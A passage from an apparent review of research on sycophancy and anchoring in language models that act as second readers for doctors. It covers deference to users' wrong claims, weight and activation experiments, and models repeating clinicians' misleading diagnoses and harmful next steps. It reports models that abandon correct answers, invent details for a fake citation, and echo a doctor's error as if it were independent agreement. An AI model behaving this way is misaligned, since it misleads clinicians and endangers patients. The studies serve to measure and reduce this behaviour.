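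But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when it came from a neutral third party. Anchoring alone can't explain this difference, because the same wrong option appears in both prompts. Social deference can explain it, but so can updating, because a user who writes "I believe" is vouching for the answer, while one who writes that a friend picked it may be passing on an answer they doubt.

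In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) varied the wording more widely, testing 14 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on about 42,000 factual questions. How confidently the user stated the opinion mattered a good deal, but remarks that should have put social pressure on the model, such as "I will be evaluating your response" and "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", hardly mattered. Varying the user's rank, expertise or pressure changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

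Accuracy fell most, from about 57% to 28%, when the prompt presented the wrong answer as one that the user and the model shared. The prompt said "We think the answer is X" and then asked "What do we think the answer is?", and X is the right reply to that question if it is read literally. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models were siding with the user.

### Does it matter who reads the answer?

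A junior doctor who defers to a consultant out of fear may give a different answer in private. Shapira and colleagues looked for the same difference in their four models. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers about equally in both conditions.

This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience. To test whether the models could identify the audience and act on that information, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user would see the reply.

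The test is good evidence against the idea that the model flatters only when the user can see its answer. But the prompt in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed much of the reason to please anyone, even when the user could see the answer. A model could also have learned to agree during training and keep agreeing when nobody is there to reward it, so the result doesn't rule out preference training as the cause.

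Another part of the paper offers some support for deference. Shapira and colleagues gave two older and much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, prompts in which the user wished for a wrong answer, using phrases such as "I really want the answer to be". A wish isn't evidence, so a model that responded only to evidence would have ignored it. Llama dropped its correct answer in 57.7% of these cases, about as often as when the user stated a belief or a doubt (57.4%), and Qwen did so more often for wishes (73.6% against 51.3%). Anchoring could also produce this result, because the wish names an answer, and a model might take "I'd be pleased if you said" as an instruction.

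### Removing part of the model

The tests so far compare answers, but different processes can produce the same answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also examined the two small models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These models have billions of weights. The researchers estimated which ones contributed most to sycophantic answers, excluded those that seemed important for ordinary tasks, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero.

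This reduced how often Llama gave up a correct answer from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same kinds of wording. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. Scores on reading, general knowledge and programming changed little.

With the weights removed, the model no longer learned from textbooks and experts as it had before, which suggests that those weights did not serve only to please the user. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim supported. A shift of 0.69 doubles the odds.

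| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source corrects the model's mistake | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the operation weakened the effect of useful corrections more than the effect of the user's mistakes. In Qwen, it weakened the effect of the mistakes more, so the damage to useful updating may vary between models.

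The researchers then repeated the selection using only prompts in which a reliable source made the claim. Of the 1,000 weights they had chosen for sycophancy, 39% were selected again in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70%, while selecting for plain factual recall recovered about 1%. Following a user and following a reliable source therefore seem to involve some of the same weights, though well over half of the selected weights differed.

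### Separate signals for users and sources

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a larger difference when they compared a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert in the subject. The verified source alone made seven of eight models abandon between 45% and 88% of their correct answers.

They then studied the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without a source's claim to get a "source direction", and found a "user direction" in the same way. This let them subtract either direction while the model was running and see which wrong answers it still followed.

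| Model | Direction removed | Change in following a wrong source | Change in following a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 points | −42 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 points | +8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 points | −16 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 points | −37 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 points | −34 points |

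In the Qwen and GPT-OSS models, removing a direction mostly affected responses to the kind of claim it came from. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona reduced source-following about as much as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from the OLMo-2 results.

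They also ran a stricter test on the three models in the table, leaving the prompt unchanged and shifting the activations from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user. This removed 55–61% of the difference between how strongly the models followed a source and how strongly they followed a user. These models respond to who made the claim, which again counts against simple anchoring.

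At first sight this conflicts with the shared weights that Shapira and colleagues found. It is also odd in its own right, because the source and user directions point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Some invented numbers show how nearly identical directions can still have separate effects. Suppose a user's claim shifts the activations by 10 units along a shared axis, meaning roughly "someone endorsed this answer", and by 3 units along an axis only for users. A source's claim shifts them by the same 10 shared units and by 3 along an axis only for sources. The similarity is then:

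(10 × 10) / (10² + 3²) = 100 / 109 = 0.92

Removing the source direction from the user's shift cuts the shared part from 10 units to 0.8 but leaves all 3 user-only units. If those 3 units determine whether the model follows a user, the model will keep following users. Kumar and Chopra suggest something like this, but say they haven't isolated the shared part.

A model can carry separate signals even if the same weights act on all of them. Removing one signal leaves the others intact, while damaging the shared weights weakens the effect of every signal. Shapira and colleagues may have damaged the shared weights that turn any endorsement into a changed answer, while Kumar and Chopra removed only one signal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and some of the disagreement may just reflect the different models the two teams used.

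Neither result shows that the models defer for social reasons. A sensible reader would also track whether a claim came from a user or a verified source, because verified sources are usually more reliable.

### Does the pattern hold in medicine?

These studies all used general-knowledge or exam questions. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions drawn from US National Institutes of Health websites. For each question, they generated a plausible false claim, which a doctor checked. They varied the user's claimed role, the evidence the user offered, and whether the claim came with the question or only after the model had answered correctly. In half the trials, the model's instructions included the verified answer. They tested five open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B.

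The models accepted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered. Both rates are low, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, the model with the highest rate, accepted the claim in 14.1% of trials after answering correctly. This result is hard to explain by anchoring, since a model anchored on whatever came first should have kept its first answer. However, Ping and colleagues note that *SycEval*, a 2025 study using questions from the same collection, found a higher rate when the claim came with the question, so the timing effect may depend on the models or the wording.

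The user's role mattered more than in Seo and colleagues' study. When the user challenged an earlier answer, the odds that the model would accept the false claim were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. This could be social deference, but it could equally be updating, since physicians know more medicine. Neither explanation fits the other roles well. The odds were 2.2 times as high for a medical student as for a layperson but only 1.2 times as high for a nurse, and neither rank nor clinical experience would put a student so far ahead of a nurse.

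Citing invented research also had mixed effects. When the false claim came with the question, the models accepted it 2.0% of the time with no evidence and 3.1% of the time with several fake sources. When the user was challenging an earlier answer, fake sources lowered the acceptance rate from 8.7% with no evidence to 5.7%.

Excessive updating alone would not predict this, since the models gave in more easily when they had less information. Social deference would explain it if the models were responding to the user's displeasure. Another explanation, from Ping and colleagues, is that a citation gives the model something to check. The two models whose written reasoning they analysed devoted a larger share of their sentences to assessing the user and the evidence when the fake sources arrived in a follow-up (24% against 18%).

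The study used consumer-health questions with one settled answer, such as how many people have a disease. It left out clinical decisions, so it didn't test the kind of question the 74-year-old woman's doctor would ask. One of the five models also judged all the answers, including its own, though its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers.

### Bias with nobody to defer to

If a model makes the same kind of error when the prompt contains no opinion, deference can't be the cause. Wang and Redelmeier tested this in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024) with ten short clinical scenarios, each in two versions with the same facts. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) gives the study's main figures.

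One scenario resembles the woman's case, in which the triage note opens with her old disease. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis every time when the description began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. Neither version included a suggested diagnosis, so this is about as close to pure anchoring as a test of a model can get.

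In another scenario, GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of responses when the prompt gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. That 63-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap in earlier studies of doctors. But GPT-4 hardly ever ignored how common a disease was when interpreting a screening test, a mistake many doctors make.

The other model, Gemini-1.0-Pro, had different biases. It did not show the framing effect in the surgery case, and it became less likely to order a test when the doctor in the scenario was under pressure to order one.

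Both models are now very old. The researchers also told them to answer as 500 different clinicians, which may have led them to imitate human mistakes. GPT-4's results also depend on the test. UC Santa Cruz's *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* reports that GPT-4 stood out among six models for its resilience on 1,273 medical exam questions that researchers had altered to include common clinical biases.

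The problem still seems relevant to newer models. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* lists anchoring among model errors and gives the example of a patient with known epilepsy who collapses. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, but the model chooses a seizure because of the patient's history.

### Does the model still have the right answer?

A model that agrees with a doctor might resemble a resident who disagrees but stays silent, or one who has been persuaded, or it might never have had a better answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that answer correctly until the user objects from models that were wrong to begin with and then defer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models rarely give way on claims they can easily check but do so more often on difficult ones, so some apparent deference is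 probably just a lack of knowledge.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose science and medicine questions that three small models answered correctly on their own but got wrong once the user named a wrong option, so ignorance couldn't explain the errors. A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each containing attention heads that move information from one part of the text to another. The researchers swapped activations between prompts with and without the user's opinion so they could find where the opinion took effect.

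In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the outcome around layer 12, before the model began retrieving an answer at layer 17. The attention heads that normally carry the correct answer at this later stage carried the user's wrong one instead. This is closer to anchoring than to deference, as when a resident hears "heart failure" before looking at the patient and then finds it. There is no sign that the model first settled on the right answer and then hid it.

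User objections that named no alternative, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", involved a largely different set of heads, several of which strongly encoded the original correct answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which looks more like the silent resident. But a head can encode an answer without suppressing it, and nobody knows whether much larger models work this way.

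Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more time to switch answers. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four small models of this kind, using conversations in which a user suggested a wrong answer to a science question. In one, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In the fifth sentence of its reasoning, it mentioned the village and began to lean towards the user's answer. The village has no bearing on the geology question, so this case looks like deference.

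Duszenko trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would give the user's answer. They were right 55–68% of the time at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%, and 73–78% of the time at the sentence that committed the model to agreeing. Every conversation contained a wrong suggestion, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting one in the activations. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning, which is compatible with the early effect that Chen and colleagues found. Duszenko also hypothesizes that models actively suppress relevant knowledge when they agree.

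In one of the models, the sentence that committed it to the user's answer was most often a plausible but false argument for that answer (41% of cases). Such an argument will look like independent support to a doctor who reads it. In an example from Ping and colleagues, Qwen3-235B failed to recognize a fake citation and invented an author and a study method for it.

In their medical trials, Ping and colleagues analysed reasoning only from cases where the prompt contained the verified answer, so the models had access to it even when they gave it up. After a challenge, the models accepted the false claim less than 2% of the time when they spent little of their reasoning re-examining their earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when they spent more than 40% of their reasoning on this. The re-examination may have caused the change of mind, or models already on their way to agreeing may have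 re-examined their answer more.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) therefore scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and sound reasoning does not make up for a final answer that sides with the user's mistake. A reply that argues for a clot and then concludes "heart failure" would be the closest a doctor could come to seeing a model defer like a resident who disagrees but stays silent.

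### What each explanation implies for a remedy

Excessive updating best explains most of these results, because models follow credible sources more than users and agree about as much when the user can't see the answer. But it doesn't explain why small models give in to users' wishes, or why the order of the facts changed GPT-4's list of diagnoses. A remedy that addresses only one cause will probably fix only part of the problem.

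If the model is anchored, the best remedy is to leave the suggested diagnosis out of the prompt. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* advises asking a neutral question or having the model compare several candidates without marking a favourite. The woman's doctor could ask it to compare heart failure, a clot and pneumonia. Other wording could still anchor the model, such as opening the prompt with "known heart failure". Asking again with the findings in a different order would show whether the order had affected the answer.

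If the model defers socially, developers could stop rewarding agreement in training, and users could tell the model not to be agreeable. Telling Llama this cut how often it gave in to wishes from 58% to 4%, and to stated beliefs and doubts from 57% to 22%. But it also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge exam from 57% to 36%. The same instruction barely changed how Qwen responded to stated beliefs and doubts. Telling the model that the doctor won't read the answer seems unlikely to help, given the result with the private grader.

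If the model updates too much, it needs to give each claim the right weight, which is harder than giving every claim less weight. The doctor could help by writing what the diagnosis is based on, for example "the triage nurse's impression, and nobody has examined her legs". Models respond to how reliable a source sounds, though none of these studies tested such a note on a diagnosis.

Making a model less responsive to suggestions in general also makes it more likely to reject correct ones. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers suggested by a user and by a credible source, when half the suggestions corrected a mistake by the model. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the credible sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

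Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 was good at telling a correction from a mistake, though Opus 5 was much less sycophantic. If half the suggestions were right and Opus 5 adopted 27% overall, it can have accepted at most 54% of the correct ones from credible sources, even if it rejected every wrong one. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to learn from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated.

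A remedy for deference to users may also do little about deference to the medical record. In Kumar and Chopra's experiments, removing the user direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by at most 11 points. The model receives the words "admission diagnosis: acute heart failure" as part of the record, not as the doctor's opinion, even if the doctor who wrote them was guessing. A model that can disagree with the doctor might still accept that diagnosis. A fair test would therefore put the wrong diagnosis in the doctor's message in some cases and in the chart in others, and would include cases in which a new scan result should change the model's diagnosis.

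## Why can an agreeable model compound a doctor's error?

When a model repeats a doctor's wrong diagnosis, the harm comes from what the doctor does after reading the reply, since the model hasn't added a new mistake.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor has read the triage note and the BNP result but hasn't looked at her legs. The doctor types the patient's age, history and high BNP into a model, lists heart failure, pneumonia and a flare of chronic lung disease as the possibilities, and says heart failure is by far the most likely. Then the doctor asks the model for its own assessment.

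Given only the findings, the model might have listed heart failure, a clot, pneumonia, a heart attack and an abnormal heart rhythm. With the doctor's list also in the prompt, it might list heart failure, pneumonia, a flare of lung disease, a heart attack and an abnormal heart rhythm. The lung disease has replaced the clot, and the list now contains all three of the doctor's ideas.

The doctor takes the overlap as a sign that two readers independently reached the same view. That makes the diagnosis of heart failure feel safer, so the doctor prescribes the drug to clear the fluid and moves on. Without the suggestion, the model would have written a list that could have prompted the doctor to check the patient's legs.

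The doctor was sensible to ask for a second opinion, but gave their own first. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the same problem on ward rounds. A teacher who has already named a diagnosis can only ask whether the resident agrees, not which finding suggested a diagnosis to them.

### What the agreement is worth

The formula for agreement between two readers shows how much the doctor loses. Take a doctor who is right 75% of the time and a deferring reader who agrees with 95% of the doctor's right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. When this reader agrees, the chance that the diagnosis is right is:

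(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50) = 0.7125 / 0.8375 = 0.85

The table compares this reader with the independent one from the earlier example and with a pure echo.

| Second reader | How often the reader agrees | Chance the diagnosis is right after agreement | Errors the reader disputes | Chance the doctor is wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 61% | 98% | 95% | 61% |
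| Deferring | 84% | 85% | 50% | 77% |
| Pure echo | 100% | 75% | 0% | No objections |

A doctor who assumes that the deferring reader is independent will be 98% confident of being right when the true probability is 85%, so the chance of error is about 1 in 7 rather than the 1 in 50 the doctor expects.

Asking again can make this worse. A doctor who opens a second chat, gets the same answer and also counts it as independent evidence would become 99.9% confident instead of 98%, while the true probability that the diagnosis is right might stay near 85%.

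The last column shows that the doctor is more likely to be wrong after an objection from the deferring reader than after one from the independent reader, because the deferring reader seldom disputes a right diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a model tends to agree should therefore give less weight to its agreement and take its objections very seriously.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because they don't measure how often the model makes the same mistake as the doctor. Suppose the doctor is right 75% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is right and whether or not it sees the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose also that when both are wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer as the doctor a quarter of the time if it hasn't seen the diagnosis, and four fifths of the time if it has. Seeing the diagnosis then lowers the chance that an answer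 they agree on is correct from 98% to 94%, though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

Models' wrong answers do seem to match the user's. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, tested six models on simulated patients who had wrongly diagnosed themselves. By chance, a third of the models' errors would have matched the patient's idea. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Accuracy also fell, by 7 to 9 percentage points for the stronger models and by 39 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. The results may differ for doctors using current models, because these six are now very old and a model has more reason to follow a doctor's opinion, which is better evidence than a patient's.

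### Who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all internists. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis.

In one group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. They then pasted these in with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then combine the two opinions in a table, marking each diagnosis as the doctor's, the AI's or both.

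Two physicians who didn't know where the answers came from scored them on a 19-point scale. The scale covers all of the reasoning, so a score of 75% does not mean three quarters of the diagnoses were right.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources such as Google | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their opinion before the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

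(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently by rounding a median of 89.5%. The 87% is an average, like the other scores.)

Both groups did better than doctors without AI. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from taking a second look, because the same doctors scored 75% on their first attempt and 82% later. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. But the AI was better at these cases than the doctors, so they could have gained just by copying more from it.

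The result most relevant to compounding came from an unplanned analysis. The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's "independent" analyses looked a lot like what the doctors had typed. Everett and colleagues therefore took 29 AI analyses from each group, covering two of the six cases, and compared both sets with the lists that doctors in the second group had written.

All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's.

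The AI that went first had not seen any doctor's list, so 3% is how often the two would match anyway. In most of the other group's complete matches, the AI was therefore probably repeating the doctor's diagnoses, yet the combined table could present them as diagnoses that both had reached. The shift was even larger in a later test that used more of these doctors' lists and covered all six cases. The share of GPT-4o's replies that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without the list to 79.4% with it.

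Of the doctors who went first, 97% said seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list. Some of that confidence was deserved, because scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, nearly always by one point out of four. The overlap analysis counted right and wrong diagnoses alike, so it can't show whether the AI repeating a doctor's mistake caused any of the lower scores.

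Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, recommends that doctors form an assessment before they consult AI. This advice need not conflict with the trial, because a doctor can write down an assessment without putting it in the prompt.

### Content steering

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term "content steering" for cases where a clinician's suggestions reappear in a model's supposedly independent output more often than the model would have produced them alone. They distinguish it from open sycophancy because it is harder to spot. A doctor can discount a reply that begins by praising their judgment, but nothing in the model's ranked list of diagnoses shows which ones came from the doctor's suggestions.

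To measure the effect, they tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 difficult cases with known answers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many of the versions differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

The researchers gave each version every case in three forms, 20 times per form: alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with misleading diagnoses and next steps. To create the misleading form, they deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model not to mimic the clinician.

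The models included the right diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's input than when they worked alone, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading input. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions.

The misleading list made a five-point difference even though it only left out the right diagnosis and didn't argue for a wrong one. It was as if the woman's doctor had typed "heart failure, pneumonia, lung disease" and not mentioned a clot. The models could list up to seven diagnoses, so they had room to add it. Lopez and colleagues point out that some models may have seen these published cases in training, which would help them keep the right answer. Difficult cases probably have the opposite effect, since a model is easier to sway when it is unsure.

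The average also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Change in how often its list included the right diagnosis, after misleading input |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17.2 points |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | −11.7 points |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | −3.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all versions | −1.6 to −4.9 points |
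| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both versions | −0.7 and +0.2 points |

Reasoning before answering seems to protect GPT-5 and Qwen3, but it made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance.

#### Harmful next steps

A wrong diagnosis leads to wrong actions, and a model can repeat those as well as the diagnosis. If the woman's doctor proposes treating her for heart failure and repeating the X-ray in the morning, a model that includes these steps in its own plan makes the delay look like standard care.

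Clinicians rated how much each misleading next step could harm the patient. They judged 246 of the steps capable of harm, from mild to fatal. The next table shows the share of steps in the two worst categories that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 replies.

| Model | Steps that could cause severe harm | Steps that could cause death |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 78% |
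| GPT-5, high reasoning | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 31% | 11% |

These figures exaggerate the doctor's influence, because one appearance in 20 replies is enough to count and the model might have suggested the step anyway. Lopez and colleagues also calculated how much the share of the harmful advice included in a typical reply rose after the model had seen that advice. It rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o but by about half a point at most for Gemini 3 Pro, which seems to have made nearly all its bad suggestions without the doctor's influence.

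That makes Gemini 3 Pro a better second reader than you'd expect from its 31%. Its mistakes are still dangerous, but they differ from the doctor's, so the doctor is more likely to notice them.

### Arguing with the model

Sometimes the model suggests the right diagnosis at first, then drops it when the doctor argues against it. For example, the model suggests a clot, and the doctor replies that the woman has had heart failure for years and her BNP is high.

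Lopez and colleagues tested this by asking each model to choose a final diagnosis from its own list. A simulated clinician then argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen correctly, or for the right one if it hadn't. An ideal second reader would change its diagnosis only when its first choice was wrong.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
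|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |

Lopez and colleagues call the models at the top conformist because they gave in to almost any argument. GPT-4o dropped the right diagnosis 78.5% of the time even when the alternative was one that no expert would have listed. The researchers call the last two models dogmatic because they mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right.

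The last column is the likelihood ratio, calculated from the other two. Suppose the doctor and the model disagree and each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then accepts the doctor's answer, the chance that the doctor is right rises from 50% to 51%, so the doctor has learned almost nothing. If GPT-5 with reasoning accepts it, the chance rises from 50% to about 80%. These ratios are rough, because the cases the models got wrong were probably harder for them than the ones they got right.

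However, GPT-5 with reasoning rejected about three quarters of the correct arguments, so a doctor who has spotted the clot can't count on persuading it. For a second reader, stubbornness still seems a better fault than giving in too easily, because the doctor makes the decision and can overrule the model. If the model withdraws a correct objection, it no longer helps the doctor catch the error.

The clinician's reasons had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases with reasons and 73.9% without. Ping and colleagues similarly found that invented sources made models harder to talk out of a correct answer. Sonnet's weakness to bare assertions matters because a hurried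 doctor is more likely to type "I think it's heart failure" than a careful argument.

Models that read medical images also defer to users. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports results from EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks the model to confirm a wrong reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med exceeded 95%, though partly because they failed to follow instructions properly. Users were most effective at changing an answer when they claimed to be senior physicians.

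### When a doctor's input helps

Withholding every opinion from a model would deprive it of useful information. One doctor in Everett's trial noticed that the AI had called a temperature of only 99.6°F (37.6°C) a fever. The AI rightly accepted the correction at once.

The averages from the *New England Journal* cases seem to favour sharing a diagnosis too. If expert input adds 20.4 points and misleading input takes away 5.4, sharing makes the model's list more accurate overall as long as the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis more than about 21% of the time:

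5.4 / (20.4 + 5.4) = 0.21

Most doctors would do better than that on ordinary patients, but much of the gain is of little use to them. If a clot is already on the doctor's list, seeing it on the model's list adds no new possibility. The losses come when the clot is missing from the doctor's list, which is when the doctor most needs someone to suggest it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the 20.4 points comes from better reasoning and how much from copying.

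A good shortlist may still help the model choose. Expert input made all 21 versions more likely to rank the right diagnosis *first*. A doctor who ranks a clot third, behind heart failure and pneumonia, could benefit a lot from a model that moves it to the top.

*Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises Rodman and Zwaan's (2026) argument in *BMJ Quality & Safety* that a model's biases don't automatically make it defective, and that researchers should ask whether a doctor with a model reasons better than a doctor alone. The AI in Everett's trial met that standard even though it echoed the doctors, who scored 82% with it and 75% without it.

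This is the right test for deciding whether to use a model. It is less useful for deciding how to use one, because a hospital can also get the model's opinion before showing it the doctor's. Average results can also improve while the remaining errors become harder to catch, since the doctor and the model now agree on them.

### Can a second reader be worse than none?

Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Whether the errors cancel depends largely on how the doctor and the model work together. When Zöller and colleagues combined lists of diagnoses that doctors and models had written separately, many errors cancelled. Showing the model the doctor's list before it writes its own removes some of that advantage.

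The final result is worse than with no model only if the doctor also searches less after hearing agreement. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose doctors working alone catch 40% of their wrong diagnoses in time, because they have doubts or order one more test. With a model, they catch 60% when it disagrees, but only 10% when it agrees and they stop looking.

| Second reader | Errors disputed, out of 100 | Errors the doctor discovers in time |
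|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| Independent | 95 | 58 |
| Deferring | 50 | 35 |
| Pure echo | 0 | 10 |

The deferring reader disputes half the errors but still leaves patients slightly worse off than having no reader, because the doctor relaxes when it agrees with the other half. With these numbers, a reader has to dispute more than 60% of errors to be worth consulting. If agreement didn't make doctors relax at all, the deferring reader would help them discover 50 errors, and even the pure echo would do no harm.

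So the argument depends heavily on how much less doctors investigate once a model has reassured them. Confidence seems to matter, since the more confident doctors in Meyer and Singh's experiment asked for fewer tests. In Everett's trial, a third of the doctors who answered before the AI asked it nothing further after its reply, compared with 11% of those who saw its opinion first. But every doctor in that third changed at least one answer, so they hadn't simply taken the reply as permission to stop. The trial's cases were also complete on paper, with no patient to examine, and Lopez and colleagues simulated the clinicians' side of the conversation. Neither study measured how often a real doctor, reassured by a model, skips the examination or scan that would have exposed the mistake.

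## Do doctors change their minds when a decision aid disagrees with them?

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor types "probably acute heart failure" and gets a reply that lists a clot first, with a question about whether one calf is bigger than the other. The model's disagreement helps her only if the doctor then does something different, such as looking at her legs.

The correction rate is the share of wrong first diagnoses that doctors replace with the right one after seeing a decision aid's advice. The abandonment rate is the share of right first diagnoses that they replace with a wrong one. A doctor whose first diagnosis is right 75% of the time makes three right diagnoses for every wrong one, so advice makes that doctor more accurate only if the correction rate is more than three times the abandonment rate.

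Both rates depend on the aid as well as the doctor, because an aid that makes the same mistake as the doctor can't correct it.

Researchers measured these rates long before chatbots. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested two programs, ILIAD, which covered 920 diseases, and Quick Medical Reference, which covered 623. The user typed in a patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. The 216 participants were hospital internists, residents and final-year medical students. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, then used one of the programs and listed them again.

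The right diagnosis was on their lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. It joined the list in 232 cases and dropped off in 117, which works out at a correction rate of 20% and an abandonment rate of 15%. Participants gained overall only because they had started out wrong in most cases. At the same rates, doctors who began with 75% accuracy would have become less accurate:

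0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.69, or 69%.

That isn't a forecast, because doctors are probably less willing to drop a right diagnosis when the case is easy. The study also had no group that took a second look without the software, so some of the changes in both directions may have had nothing to do with the advice.

### Why doctors discount an objection

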